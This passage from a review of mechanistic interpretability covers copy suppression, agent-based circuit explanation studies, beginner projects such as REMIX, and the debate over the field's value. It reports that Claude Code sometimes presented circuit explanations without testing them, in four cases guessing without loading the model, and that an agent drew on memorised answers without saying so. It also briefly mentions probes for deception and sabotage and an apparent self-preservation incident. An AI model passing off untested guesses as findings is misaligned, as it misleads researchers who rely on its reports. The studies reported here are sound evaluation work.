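The new role makes predictions that the old one doesn't. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head should suppress another "Adobe", and it does. It should also counteract induction heads on repeated random tokens, where they promote the token that followed the current one earlier. It does so more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues conclude that a component can look like part of a task-specific algorithm when it is doing something more general.

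It is still unclear why training produces such a head. Wang and colleagues guessed that negative name movers make the model less confident. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 takes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, but this would also happen if the head's purpose were to correct earlier heads that copy too readily. GPT-2 small also uses one matrix for both input and output, which could make it repeat the current token, and a third theory is that the head compensates for this. That can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use two matrices.

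### The same heads on other words

Even if a role is right for one task, the head may have others. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, looked for these without running the model on any text. For each head, they multiplied the token vectors by W_OV and then by the unembedding matrix. The resulting table shows how strongly the head would promote each token after reading any other token. They then scored the head on 20 relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense:

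```
score for a relation = share of its word pairs (s, t) for which t is among
                       the k tokens that the head promotes most after reading s
```

For models such as GPT-2, k was 1 for copying and 10 for most other relations. A head counted as performing a relation if its score was at least 15 percent. Elhelo and Geva also counted heads that suppress t instead of promoting it.

Elhelo and Geva's method identified the name movers and negative name movers in the IOI circuit. It also found additional functions for every previously labelled head they examined. They sorted the relations into four categories: knowledge, language, translation, and simple operations such as copying. Of the classified heads, 38 percent in GPT-2 XL had relations from more than one category, compared with 20 percent in two Pythia models and 11 percent in two Llama 3.1 models. Heads in smaller models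 seem to have more functions each.

These relations affect the models' answers. When Elhelo and Geva removed the heads that map countries to their capitals from Pythia 12B, its accuracy on capitals fell from 97 percent to zero. Removing random heads lowered it only to 95 percent, and removing the capital heads hardly changed accuracy on unrelated tasks.

The evidence about any single head is weaker. The 15 percent threshold is low, so a head can count as performing a relation that it gets wrong for most words. The method also ignores W_QK, so it shows what a head would write after reading a word but not whether it ever attends to such words. For some relations, the surrounding text changed what heads did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the calculated score for "word to last letter" and the heads' actual outputs fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the heads could attend to the rest of the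 prompt.

Elhelo and Geva also found 25 heads in GPT-2 small that copy or suppress names but that earlier work had not labelled as doing so. If these heads play no part in IOI, it must be because of where they attend. A researcher who tested only what the heads write would have counted them all as name movers.

### An agent on six published circuits

Assigning roles takes a lot of time, so researchers have begun using language models to do it. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, and gave it the components of six published circuits. These were the IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and the circuits for greater-than, acronyms, coloured objects and entity tracking.

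The agent studied one component at a time, starting from 20 prompts. It could inspect attention patterns, apply the logit lens and patch activations, including on prompts it wrote. In each round, it interpreted the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function.

GPT-5, acting as judge, matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. Agreement was fairly high but usually incomplete. A simpler system, in which Claude explained one batch of results in a single pass, did about as well as the agent. The doubtful labels for head 2.6 and the entity-tracking heads show that some disagreements came from problems in the published descriptions.

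Agreement can also overstate how good an explanation is, because the judge chose from a short list. The greater-than task has only two published groups of components, heads that carry the start year and MLP layers that compare years. A judge can choose between them just by knowing whether the component is a head or an MLP layer.

Such a match can hide disagreement about which component does what. In one explanation, the agent concluded that head 9.9, a name mover, identifies the human recipient of an action. This fits the head's behaviour on IOI prompts, but according to Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads determine which name head 9.9 attends to, and head 9.9 then copies that name. The agent's tools did not include path patching, so it could not directly test which earlier heads influenced head 9.9.

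### Had the model already read the answer?

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit, without giving it any experiments or web access. It listed all the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous token heads by number. It also listed the three duplicate token heads, but added two wrong ones. GPT-5 also recalled parts of the circuit, but less accurately. For instance, it wrote that head 10.7 suppresses the repeated name, when the head suppresses the right answer.

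Claude had the published answer in memory, but nothing in its work made this obvious. It never mentioned that it recognised the task, most of its explanations used different terms from the paper's, and it made mistakes. On entity tracking, Claude stated that it did not recognise the circuit, but it could still guess a mechanism broadly like the published one. Because there are so few well-known circuits, a good guess may be enough to agree with a paper.

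To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results it received for IOI:

```
reported result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result
```

Accuracy changed little at low values of α but fell sharply above 0.7. If Claude had been reciting the paper, shuffling the results should not have mattered, so memory can't explain all of its performance. Accuracy may have held steady at lower values because Claude fell back on memory or because it recognised the real pattern through the noise.

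### Swapping two heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. They exchanged the weights that determine where two heads attend, then separately the weights that determine what they write, and measured how far the model's predictions moved on 40 prompts:

```
distance between two heads = ½ × ( change after exchanging W_QK
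                                 + change after exchanging W_OV )
```

They then scored each grouping of the heads from −1 to 1. The score is high when heads are closer to others in their own group than to those in the nearest other group.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
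| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups of components score clearly better than random ones, which is independent evidence that the people who chose them had found real structure. But none scores above 0.21, so the boundaries between groups are not sharp. For coloured objects, the published groups are no better than those from the two automatic systems.

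The test evaluates how heads are grouped but not whether their roles are described correctly, so renaming the name movers "verb detectors" would not change their score. Two heads that barely affect the task would also seem alike, even if they do different things, because exchanging them would change little.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *S^3martCirc*, try to take judgement out of the descriptions as well. They use only two roles, transforming information and passing it on, and assign them by measuring how much each component changes the similarities between token positions. The resulting roles are repeatable but much less informative. For example, name movers and negative name movers both count as transforming information, even though they have opposite effects on the answer.

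### Agents on circuits with known roles

A better test of an agent uses circuits that no paper has explained but whose components have known roles. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small transformers from InterpBench that were trained to follow known programs. It leaves out InterpBench's two IOI models because an agent might remember the published circuit. Each model's program shows what each component does, which gives the paper 163 components with known roles.

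Their agent observes a component, proposes a role, and then plans and runs an experiment that changes the component's activity. If the result refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times. At the end, it describes the component in words, chooses one of five tags for it and infers the circuit's overall task. One tag is for components that detect something, such as whether the current token is "x".

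Khan and colleagues tested four models. Two of the four, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored all the descriptions and inferred tasks. Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two scores, partly because a model may favour its own answers. People rated the planned experiments for a sample of 17 components:

| Model | Right tag | Description (0–1) | Right overall task | Experiment plan (0–2) | Code that ran without error |
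|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look because one tag is right for 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always chose it would score 44 percent. The description scores are a stricter measure, and the best was 0.59. The circuits also have only about two components on average.

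Most failures came after the agent had proposed a role. In the sample of 17 components, the first three models' proposals almost always followed from what they had observed. But many of the planned experiments tested only part of the proposal, and others failed because of programming errors. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that ran more reliably, but it planned worse experiments.

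Leaving out the experiments lowered Claude's tag accuracy from 79 to 73 percent and its accuracy on the overall task from 75 to 65 percent. An agent can therefore often name the right role without testing it, so a correct explanation is no evidence that the agent ran a test. Khan and colleagues saw this more directly when they gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on the same Claude model but without their procedure. It inferred the overall task as accurately as their own agent did, but it changed the activity of a component in only 15 of the 31 cases. In four others, it never loaded the model being studied and guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs.

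Khan and colleagues also tried their agent on ten components of Llama-3-8B that an earlier study had linked to adding three numbers. They worked out the reference roles themselves through interventions, and three people rated the agent's descriptions:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

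Gemini gave the best descriptions of the constructed circuits but by far the worst here. Some of these components write outputs that point towards the answer but have little effect when researchers intervene on them. Gemini often treated such components as causes of the answer. People make the same mistake when they rely on direct logit attribution alone. The test covered only ten components from one circuit, so this ranking of the models may not hold elsewhere.

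## How beginners learn and practise circuit finding

The greater-than circuit and ACDC studies described above both grew partly out of a month-long programme that required no experience in interpretability. Other beginners have started with university courses, online exercises or hackathons. Some of their reports describe mistakes that a published paper would leave out, so they are useful evidence of how searches by hand go wrong.

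### Redwood's REMIX programme

In October 2022, Redwood Research invited applications to its Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), held in Berkeley that winter. The organisers, Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, expected to accept 30 to 50 people for at least a month each, and Redwood would pay for their housing, travel and time (*Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, 2022).

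Applicants had to be comfortable with Python, linear algebra and a numerical library such as PyTorch, and they took programming tests and an interview. Anyone who didn't understand the transformer first had to work through materials on building one. The organisers particularly wanted people who had done empirical science in any field, including economics and biology. They described the core skill as "rigorous curiosity", a drive to think of all the ways a model might be producing a behaviour and to narrow them down by experiment.

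The first week was for training, with a set curriculum and programming in pairs:

| Day | Planned exercise |
|---|---|
| Monday | use Redwood's software to read out heads' outputs and intervene on them |
| Tuesday | replicate results about induction heads in a small language model |
| Wednesday | investigate the same heads with causal scrubbing |
| Thursday | replicate a causal scrubbing study of a small model that judges whether brackets balance |
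| Friday | replicate some of the IOI results |

After that, participants would work in small groups, mostly on new behaviours in a single model, probably GPT-2 small.

Redwood had previously thought that a large group working in parallel would produce unreliable results, because the field had no clear standard of evidence for explanations. Causal scrubbing seemed to provide one. It automatically derives many tests from a stated hypothesis, so reviewers don't have to judge whether each group chose sensible experiments. Participants could explore with any method, but they had to apply causal scrubbing to all serious work before submitting it for internal review. Nadeau and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure can't confirm a hypothesis. The false hypotheses that later got perfect scores show that it doesn't reliably reject false ones either, so it was less effective at screening out bad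 explanations than the plan required.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the organisers, believed that the research would probably be worth the money and perhaps the organisers' time. But he also saw strong reasons for scepticism, since large groups rarely make progress on research in this way. The organisers therefore went ahead partly to train people and to learn how to run large projects. Shlegeris also raised the streetlight objection, that the behaviours were unusually easy to explain.

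There is little documentation of the programme's results. A Redwood Research page about REMIX lists none, but two papers acknowledge the programme. Hanna and colleagues credit it with many of the ideas, techniques and collaborations behind their greater-than study, and Redwood continued to support them with computing and travel afterwards. Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC would not have been possible without Redwood's support through the programme, during which Oliver Hayman worked on an earlier prototype.

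These two papers are among the better known in the field, which is a good result for the programme if it was essential to both. But without a list of the other projects, we can't tell how many participants finished a project. The two groups also had experienced members. For example, Conmy had already worked on the IOI circuit.

### Courses, exercises and hackathons

Beginners can also learn circuit finding without spending a month in Berkeley. The Northeastern course mentioned earlier spends a week on circuits, and ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, publishes its exercises online. One exercise, written by Callum McDougall, who also led the study of copy suppression, takes students through the IOI circuit. Beginners have reused its code in later projects. Rai and colleagues maintain an online collection of papers for further reading.

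Most of these routes depend on free software. Nanda's library TransformerLens loads models such as GPT-2 small and lets a researcher save or replace any head's output with a few lines of code. Its demonstration notebook uses direct logit attribution, activation patching and attention plots to analyse IOI, and a beginner can change the prompts to run the same analysis on another task. Nanda also made Neuroscope, which shows the texts on which a given neuron is most active, and the Induction Mosaic, which shows which heads in a range of models behave like induction heads.

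Hackathons give beginners a deadline and a small problem. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, has held several on interpretability, and entries sometimes reach the research literature. For instance, Mathwin and colleagues' preliminary circuit for gendered pronouns began as a hackathon entry in 2023.

Beginners can choose problems from lists that researchers publish. Nanda's *200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability* includes some small enough for a first attempt, such as how a model continues "1 2 3 4". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is a newer list, written by researchers from more than a dozen organisations.

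Beginners who prefer writing search algorithms to interpreting attention heads can enter a competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes one based on the MIB benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods. A common benchmark gives entrants quick feedback, but the circuit part of the contest scores only how well methods locate circuits, so entrants get no practice in explaining what the components do.

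No controlled study seems to have examined how beginners learn to find circuits, or which way of learning works best. Nadeau and colleagues mention that participants in an earlier Redwood bootcamp gave it 9.2 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. But that was a general machine learning course, and the score measures satisfaction rather than skill. The rest of the evidence is project reports and teachers' advice.

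### Weekdays and months

The first project, *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, had four authors and a supervisor, Arthur Conmy. Gould and colleagues studied how the model completes "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" with "Tuesday". The task has only seven prompts, one for each day, and the model gets them all right.

They began by ablating each head in three ways. They set its output to zero, then replaced it with its average over sentences in which only the day was random ("If today is house, tomorrow is") or over sentences with almost no relevant content ("If dog is tree, her is"). Head 10.3 mattered most with both averages. With zeros, two other heads seemed equally important, which shows why it helps to try more than one replacement.

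Next, they applied the logit lens to each head's output. Head 9.1 was the only one that ranked the right day above the other six on every prompt. Head 10.3 mostly promoted the day already in the prompt. This gave them the simple hypothesis that head 9.1 promotes the next day and head 10.3 keeps the model predicting days.

Their best experiment concerns the word "tomorrow". After layer 8, the logit lens showed "tomorrow" as the model's top prediction on all but one prompt, although it is the wrong answer. The group suspected that this helps head 9.1 attend to the day. To test the idea, they added or subtracted multiples of the unembedding vector for "tomorrow" at that point:

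| Multiple added | Attention of head 9.1 to the day |
|---|---|
| −5 | 0.03 |
| −1 | 0.15 |
| 0 (normal) | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.75 |

A vector of this kind might also have other effects, especially at the larger values. But the attention changes in the predicted direction both ways, which is much better evidence than an attention plot.

Testing the circuit on its own was harder. When the group replaced everything else with averages, heads 9.1 and 10.3 still promoted sensible words, but the damaged residual stream outweighed their contribution. Adding three heads from layer 8 solved this, at least when the group read the answer after layer 10 rather than at the end of the model. With the less relevant averages, they also needed head 6.9, which copies the day.

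They then assembled the parts differently, feeding the output of the first MLP layer straight to heads 9.1 and 10.3, forcing both heads to attend only to the day, and passing the result through layer 9's MLP. This arrangement got all seven days right. It made one mistake on months, which the group had not used to build it, completing July with "Aug" instead of "August".

With numbers, an even simpler arrangement around head 9.1 was right on 83 of 100 prompts, while the full model did badly even on numbers up to 10. Gould and colleagues take this as a sign that a small circuit can outperform the model that contains it. They may be right, but the result also shows that the arrangement doesn't describe what the full model does. In the intact model, head 9.1 puts most of its attention on the first token, a difficulty the researchers removed by setting its attention themselves. They established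 the narrower but still interesting result that the head can turn an item into its successor. According to a later comment on the post, which refers to a follow-up paper, the behaviour extends far beyond this one head.

The post does not compare the circuit with random sets of heads or test whether every part is needed. It also uses only seven prompts, too few to set any weekdays aside for a final test, though the months partly make up for this.

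### Number sequences

The second project, *One is 1* (L, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), is a hackathon entry on Nanda's "1 2 3 4" problem. It compared how GPT-2 small continues sequences of digits, number words, months, weekdays and letters. The corrupted prompts replaced the last item with a repeat of the one before it, as in "1 2 3 3", so that the model would predict a different answer.

They ran Nanda's demonstration notebook on each kind of sequence. In the patching results, head 9.1 again had the largest effect on digits, number words, months and weekdays, and was nearly level with head 10.7 on letters. The first four kinds of sequence also had most of their other top heads in common. Letters shared far fewer, but the model continued few letter sequences correctly, so that comparison is weak.

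Attention patterns were hard to interpret because every token in "1 2 3 4" is a number. A head that attends to the last number could be doing so because it is a number or just because it is recent. L and colleagues switched to prompts such as "Adam is 1. Bob is 2. Claire is 3", in which names and other words separate the numbers. They also tried repeating "A is A" several times to check whether the heads were just following the pattern "X is Y". Some of the later heads behaved the same way, but the early heads that seemed to match similar tokens no longer appeared. The researchers acknowledged that a single prompt was not a thorough test.

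For the final test, they kept the ten heads with the largest positive effects on digits and replaced the other heads with averages. They reused the ARENA code for this. The table gives average logit differences:

| Heads kept | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.62 | 3.42 | 6.83 |
| Top ten from the digit prompts | 3.02 | 3.03 | 6.03 |
| Only 9.1 | 1.53 | 2.11 | 4.15 |
| Random circuits, average | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

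The top ten heads keep 65 percent of the score on digits and 88 percent on the other two. This is odd, because the circuit was chosen on digits. The choice of averages may explain it. To test sequences of numbers from 1 to 10, L and colleagues took averages over sequences from 11 to 20, which also go up by one, so the averages could still contain the information that the next number should be one higher. Wang and colleagues made a similar mistake when they first averaged over ordinary IOI prompts.

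L and colleagues recognised the problem and said they would not include the results in a formal paper, but they published them so that other beginners could avoid the same mistakes. They also reported that averaging over the prompts they were testing inflated the scores further. They concluded that similar sequences share important heads, but that they had not found a faithful circuit.

They checked their code more carefully than many published studies report. They confirmed that a circuit containing every head scored the same as the full model. The sequence circuit scored low on IOI prompts, so it did not do well on every task. They also compared it with 20 random circuits. None of these checks could detect the problem with the averages, because the heads outside the random circuits were set to the same averages.

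The entry also reports that on prompts beginning "One is 1", head 10.7 attended strongly to the latest number word, but only when the words were capitalised. The group spent time looking for a special role for the head in handling number words and found nothing more. McDougall and colleagues' account of head 10.7 suggests that the head may simply have been suppressing the capitalised word because the model was about to repeat it. Checking what the model was predicting at that point might have saved the group some time.

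### Verb endings

David Demitri Africa of the University of Cambridge was the sole author of *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* and had a limit of 80 hours. The aim was to find the heads that make the model prefer "walks" after "Alice" and "walk" after "Alice and Bob". The prompts varied in six ways, including tense, negation and the use of pronouns. There were 100 prompts for each of the 64 combinations, or 6,400 in total.

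The search replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt that had the opposite answer, then ranked the heads by the change in logit difference. Starting from the top of the ranking, it added heads that made the circuit more accurate and stopped when further heads no longer helped. All the other heads had outputs from randomly chosen prompts. The author repeated the search for harder versions of the task:

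| Version | Heads in the circuit | Circuit's accuracy | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 12 | 65% | 70% |
| Plural subject | 23 | 53% | 88% |
| Negation | 29 | 53% | 91% |
| Pronoun | 22 | 57% | 88% |
| Past tense | 55 | 63% | 86% |
| Opening word or phrase | 82 | 78% | 91% |
| Irregular verb | 97 | 82% | 93% |
| All combined | 125 | 80% | 100% |

The basic circuit looks small and almost as good as the model, but the score compares only two verb forms, so guessing would be right half the time. The model is right on 70 percent of the basic prompts (63 percent in another table in the same paper), so there is little behaviour for a circuit to explain. On plurals and negation, the circuits are barely better than guessing, and the largest one contains 87 percent of the model's heads. The author advises scepticism about conclusions from the weaker circuits.

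Some of the prompts are also flawed. For "Surprisingly, Alice", the right answer is "walks" and the wrong one is "walked", although both are grammatical and nothing in the sentence favours either. The example of an irregular verb is "eats", but "eat" is irregular only in its past forms. The paper explains the 97-head circuit by saying that irregular forms have to be memorised, which a prompt with the answer "eats" doesn't test.

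The paper calls its method path patching, but the procedure it describes replaces a head's whole output, which is activation patching. The ranking therefore doesn't distinguish heads that affect the answer directly from those that affect it through other heads.

To find out what the twelve heads do, the author looked at their attention on four sentences and sorted the heads into groups, such as those that attend to the subject and those that attend to "and". The sentences already included the verb, so part of this attention came after the point where the model has to choose a verb. The author calls the groups tentative and notes that some heads may simply attend to the first word. The paper doesn't test these roles by intervention or compare the circuits with random ones, and it leaves out the MLP layers.

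### Mistakes that recur

The three projects omitted different checks:

| Check | Weekdays | Number sequences | Verb endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model does the task well | yes | yes, except on letters | not on the basic version |
| More than one kind of replacement | yes | yes, but both averages kept relevant information | no |
| Comparison with random circuits | none reported | yes | none reported |
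| MLP layers | two included | a few neurons examined | left out |
| Proposed roles tested by intervention | partly | hardly | no |

The earliest mistakes were the most serious. Careful patching can't make up for a prompt that doesn't determine the answer or a model that can hardly do the task. A poor choice of replacement values has a similar effect because every later score depends on it. All three groups had working code within their time limits, and none of these problems would have caused an error message.

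Another common mistake is naming a head based on only a glance at its attention. L and colleagues compared their heads with those in the IOI circuit, but wrote that the S-inhibition heads attend to the indirect object, when these heads attend mainly to the second mention of the subject. A beginner who takes a role from a published circuit should therefore look up the evidence for it as well as the name.

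A crude test can also lead someone to give up a hunch that only needed another component. The first weekday test, in which heads 9.1 and 10.3 failed on their own, could easily have done this. A Redwood researcher quoted by Nadeau and colleagues describes the work as a cycle of noticing something odd, forming a vague idea and devising a test, which usually shows that the idea was partly right.

In The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda warns about the opposite tendency. He sees many people, especially those who come to the field through theoretical arguments, form elegant hypotheses from toy models and never check them in real language models. The three projects avoided this by using GPT-2 small from the start, but it can tempt anyone who has just worked through the tidy account of induction heads in two-layer models.

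### A sequence for a first project

These reports and the methods in earlier sections suggest the following order of work:

1. **Reproduce something known.** Load GPT-2 small in TransformerLens and check that the average logit difference on IOI prompts is close to the published 3.56. Then confirm that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 have large direct contributions. If they don't, the code is probably wrong.
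2. **Pick a new task with a one-token answer.** Measure accuracy on about a hundred prompts before doing anything else. If the choice is between two words and the model is right 65 percent of the time, find another task.
3. **Read the prompts.** Check that each one determines its answer, that both answers are one token long, and that clean and corrupted versions have the same length. Set some prompts aside for the end.
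4. **Write down what the replacement prompts still have in common with the originals.** This takes a few minutes and would have exposed the problem with sequences from 11 to 20.
5. **Localise from large to small.** Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching layers and positions before individual heads. Direct logit attribution gives a second ranking to compare with the first.
6. **State an explanation and a rival, then find prompts on which they disagree.** The "Adam is 1" sentences did this for heads that attend to numbers and heads that attend to recent tokens.
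7. **Test the circuit alone.** Use at least two kinds of replacement, and compare it with random circuits of the same size. A circuit with every head in it should match the model exactly.
8. **Look at individual prompts.** Count how often the circuit and the model choose the same answer, separately for prompts the model gets right and wrong.
9. **Try the prompts set aside in step 3, then a related task.** If the circuit does much better than the full model, look for information that the experiment has given it.

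Path patching fits between steps 6 and 7, once there are only a few connections left to test. A beginner with only a weekend could stop after step 6 and still have a useful result, as long as they describe it as a list of important heads, not as a circuit.

Keeping a record of failed experiments also helps. Readers have probably learned more from L and colleagues' few paragraphs about their averages than they would have from another list of heads.

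### What coding agents have changed

As of 2026, a learner can ask a coding agent to write most of the code for these steps. This removes one reason for skipping checks such as comparing a circuit with random ones or trying a second replacement, which take little extra code. The time limit that led to a simple search in the verb project would matter less today.

Agents are less dependable when they choose and interpret the experiments. They can give a plausible account of a circuit without testing it, as Claude Code sometimes did in Khan and colleagues' study. A learner who reads only the final explanation might not notice, but could find out by asking for the score before and after each intervention and rerunning one intervention by hand.

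Well-known tasks have also become less useful as practice with an agent. An agent that reports the right IOI heads may have recalled them from the published paper instead of finding them by experiment. IOI is still good for checking one's own code, because the answer is known, but an unpublished task is better for practising discovery.

These observations come from tests of agents. No study seems to have measured whether beginners who use agents become better researchers, or whether they miss out on the practice of debugging their own experiments.

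### Changing advice to newcomers

In *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Nanda advises people to spend no more than about a month on the basics, then do small projects of a few days each, followed by research sprints of one or two weeks. He recommends using language models throughout. Short projects come first because beginners get quick feedback on skills such as coding and designing experiments, while learning to judge which problems are worth months of work takes much longer.

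Beginners can still find a circuit as an exercise, but Nanda has changed his view of what such exercises should lead to. He published the list of problems that the hackathon group used, and he spent much of his earlier work reverse-engineering small models. In late 2025, he and his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. They now choose problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on tasks with a clear result.

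Nanda gave examples of useful work in an interview with 80,000 Hours. One is using probes, which take little compute, to check a model's activations for signs of deception or sabotage. Another is using interpretability to help investigate incidents, such as one in which a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself but turned out to be confused. Using a probe doesn't require finding a circuit first, so a newcomer who wants to do this work could reasonably spend less time on path patching and more on probes and experimental design.

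### Is the practice worth it?

Doubts about the value of reverse engineering were common before Nanda changed direction. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues debated the question at length. The sceptical opening position was that current work was far from useful and explained too little of models' performance. It allowed that the methods might slowly become powerful enough, since it is hard to be confident that a new field will fail.

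*Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* discusses reverse-engineering puzzles that its author set for other researchers. The author set them because the field seemed to have almost no clear examples of reverse engineering solving a problem that nobody had selected for being solvable that way. It is fair to ask for such examples, but most published circuits in language models don't qualify, and neither do most beginners' projects.

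Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), arguing that years of effort have produced little insight into how AI systems behave and that the underlying aim is mistaken. A large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and may have no explanation of its parts that is both accurate and short enough for a person to understand. They would rather start from patterns across the whole network and work downwards. Circuits found by hand give this argument some support. For example, the multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla fitted less well when the answer letters changed, and even the IOI circuit leaves out what the MLP layers do.

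But the argument doesn't show that every behaviour is like this. Copy suppression is a short description of one head, and it accounts for most of that head's direct effect on ordinary text. The dispute is partly about how much of a large model can be described this briefly, and evidence from GPT-2 small can't settle that.

Nadeau and colleagues made a more modest case for circuit finding as basic science. A researcher can rerun a network exactly, change one feature of the input and record anything inside it, which is impossible with a brain. At the time, nobody knew how similar different models are inside, or how often a behaviour comes from separate parts with recognisable functions. Many small studies could help answer such questions even if no single circuit had a practical use. Nadeau and colleagues also hoped that some projects would find something unexpected, as the IOI researchers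 did when they found heads that pass on the position of a name as well as the name itself.

Beginners' projects contribute to this only if others can combine their results. Two of the three projects above point to head 9.1 using different prompts and methods, which makes the finding more believable than either project could alone. The verb circuits add much less because the accuracy figures are too low to show what the heads explain.

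Circuit finding is easier to defend as training. A project on GPT-2 small costs little and produces its first results within minutes. The beginner also has to choose a control condition and think of rival explanations, as in most other empirical work on language models. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection doesn't apply to a project meant mainly to train the researcher. However, a beginner could learn the same skills from a project with a practical measure of success, and nobody has compared the two kinds of project.
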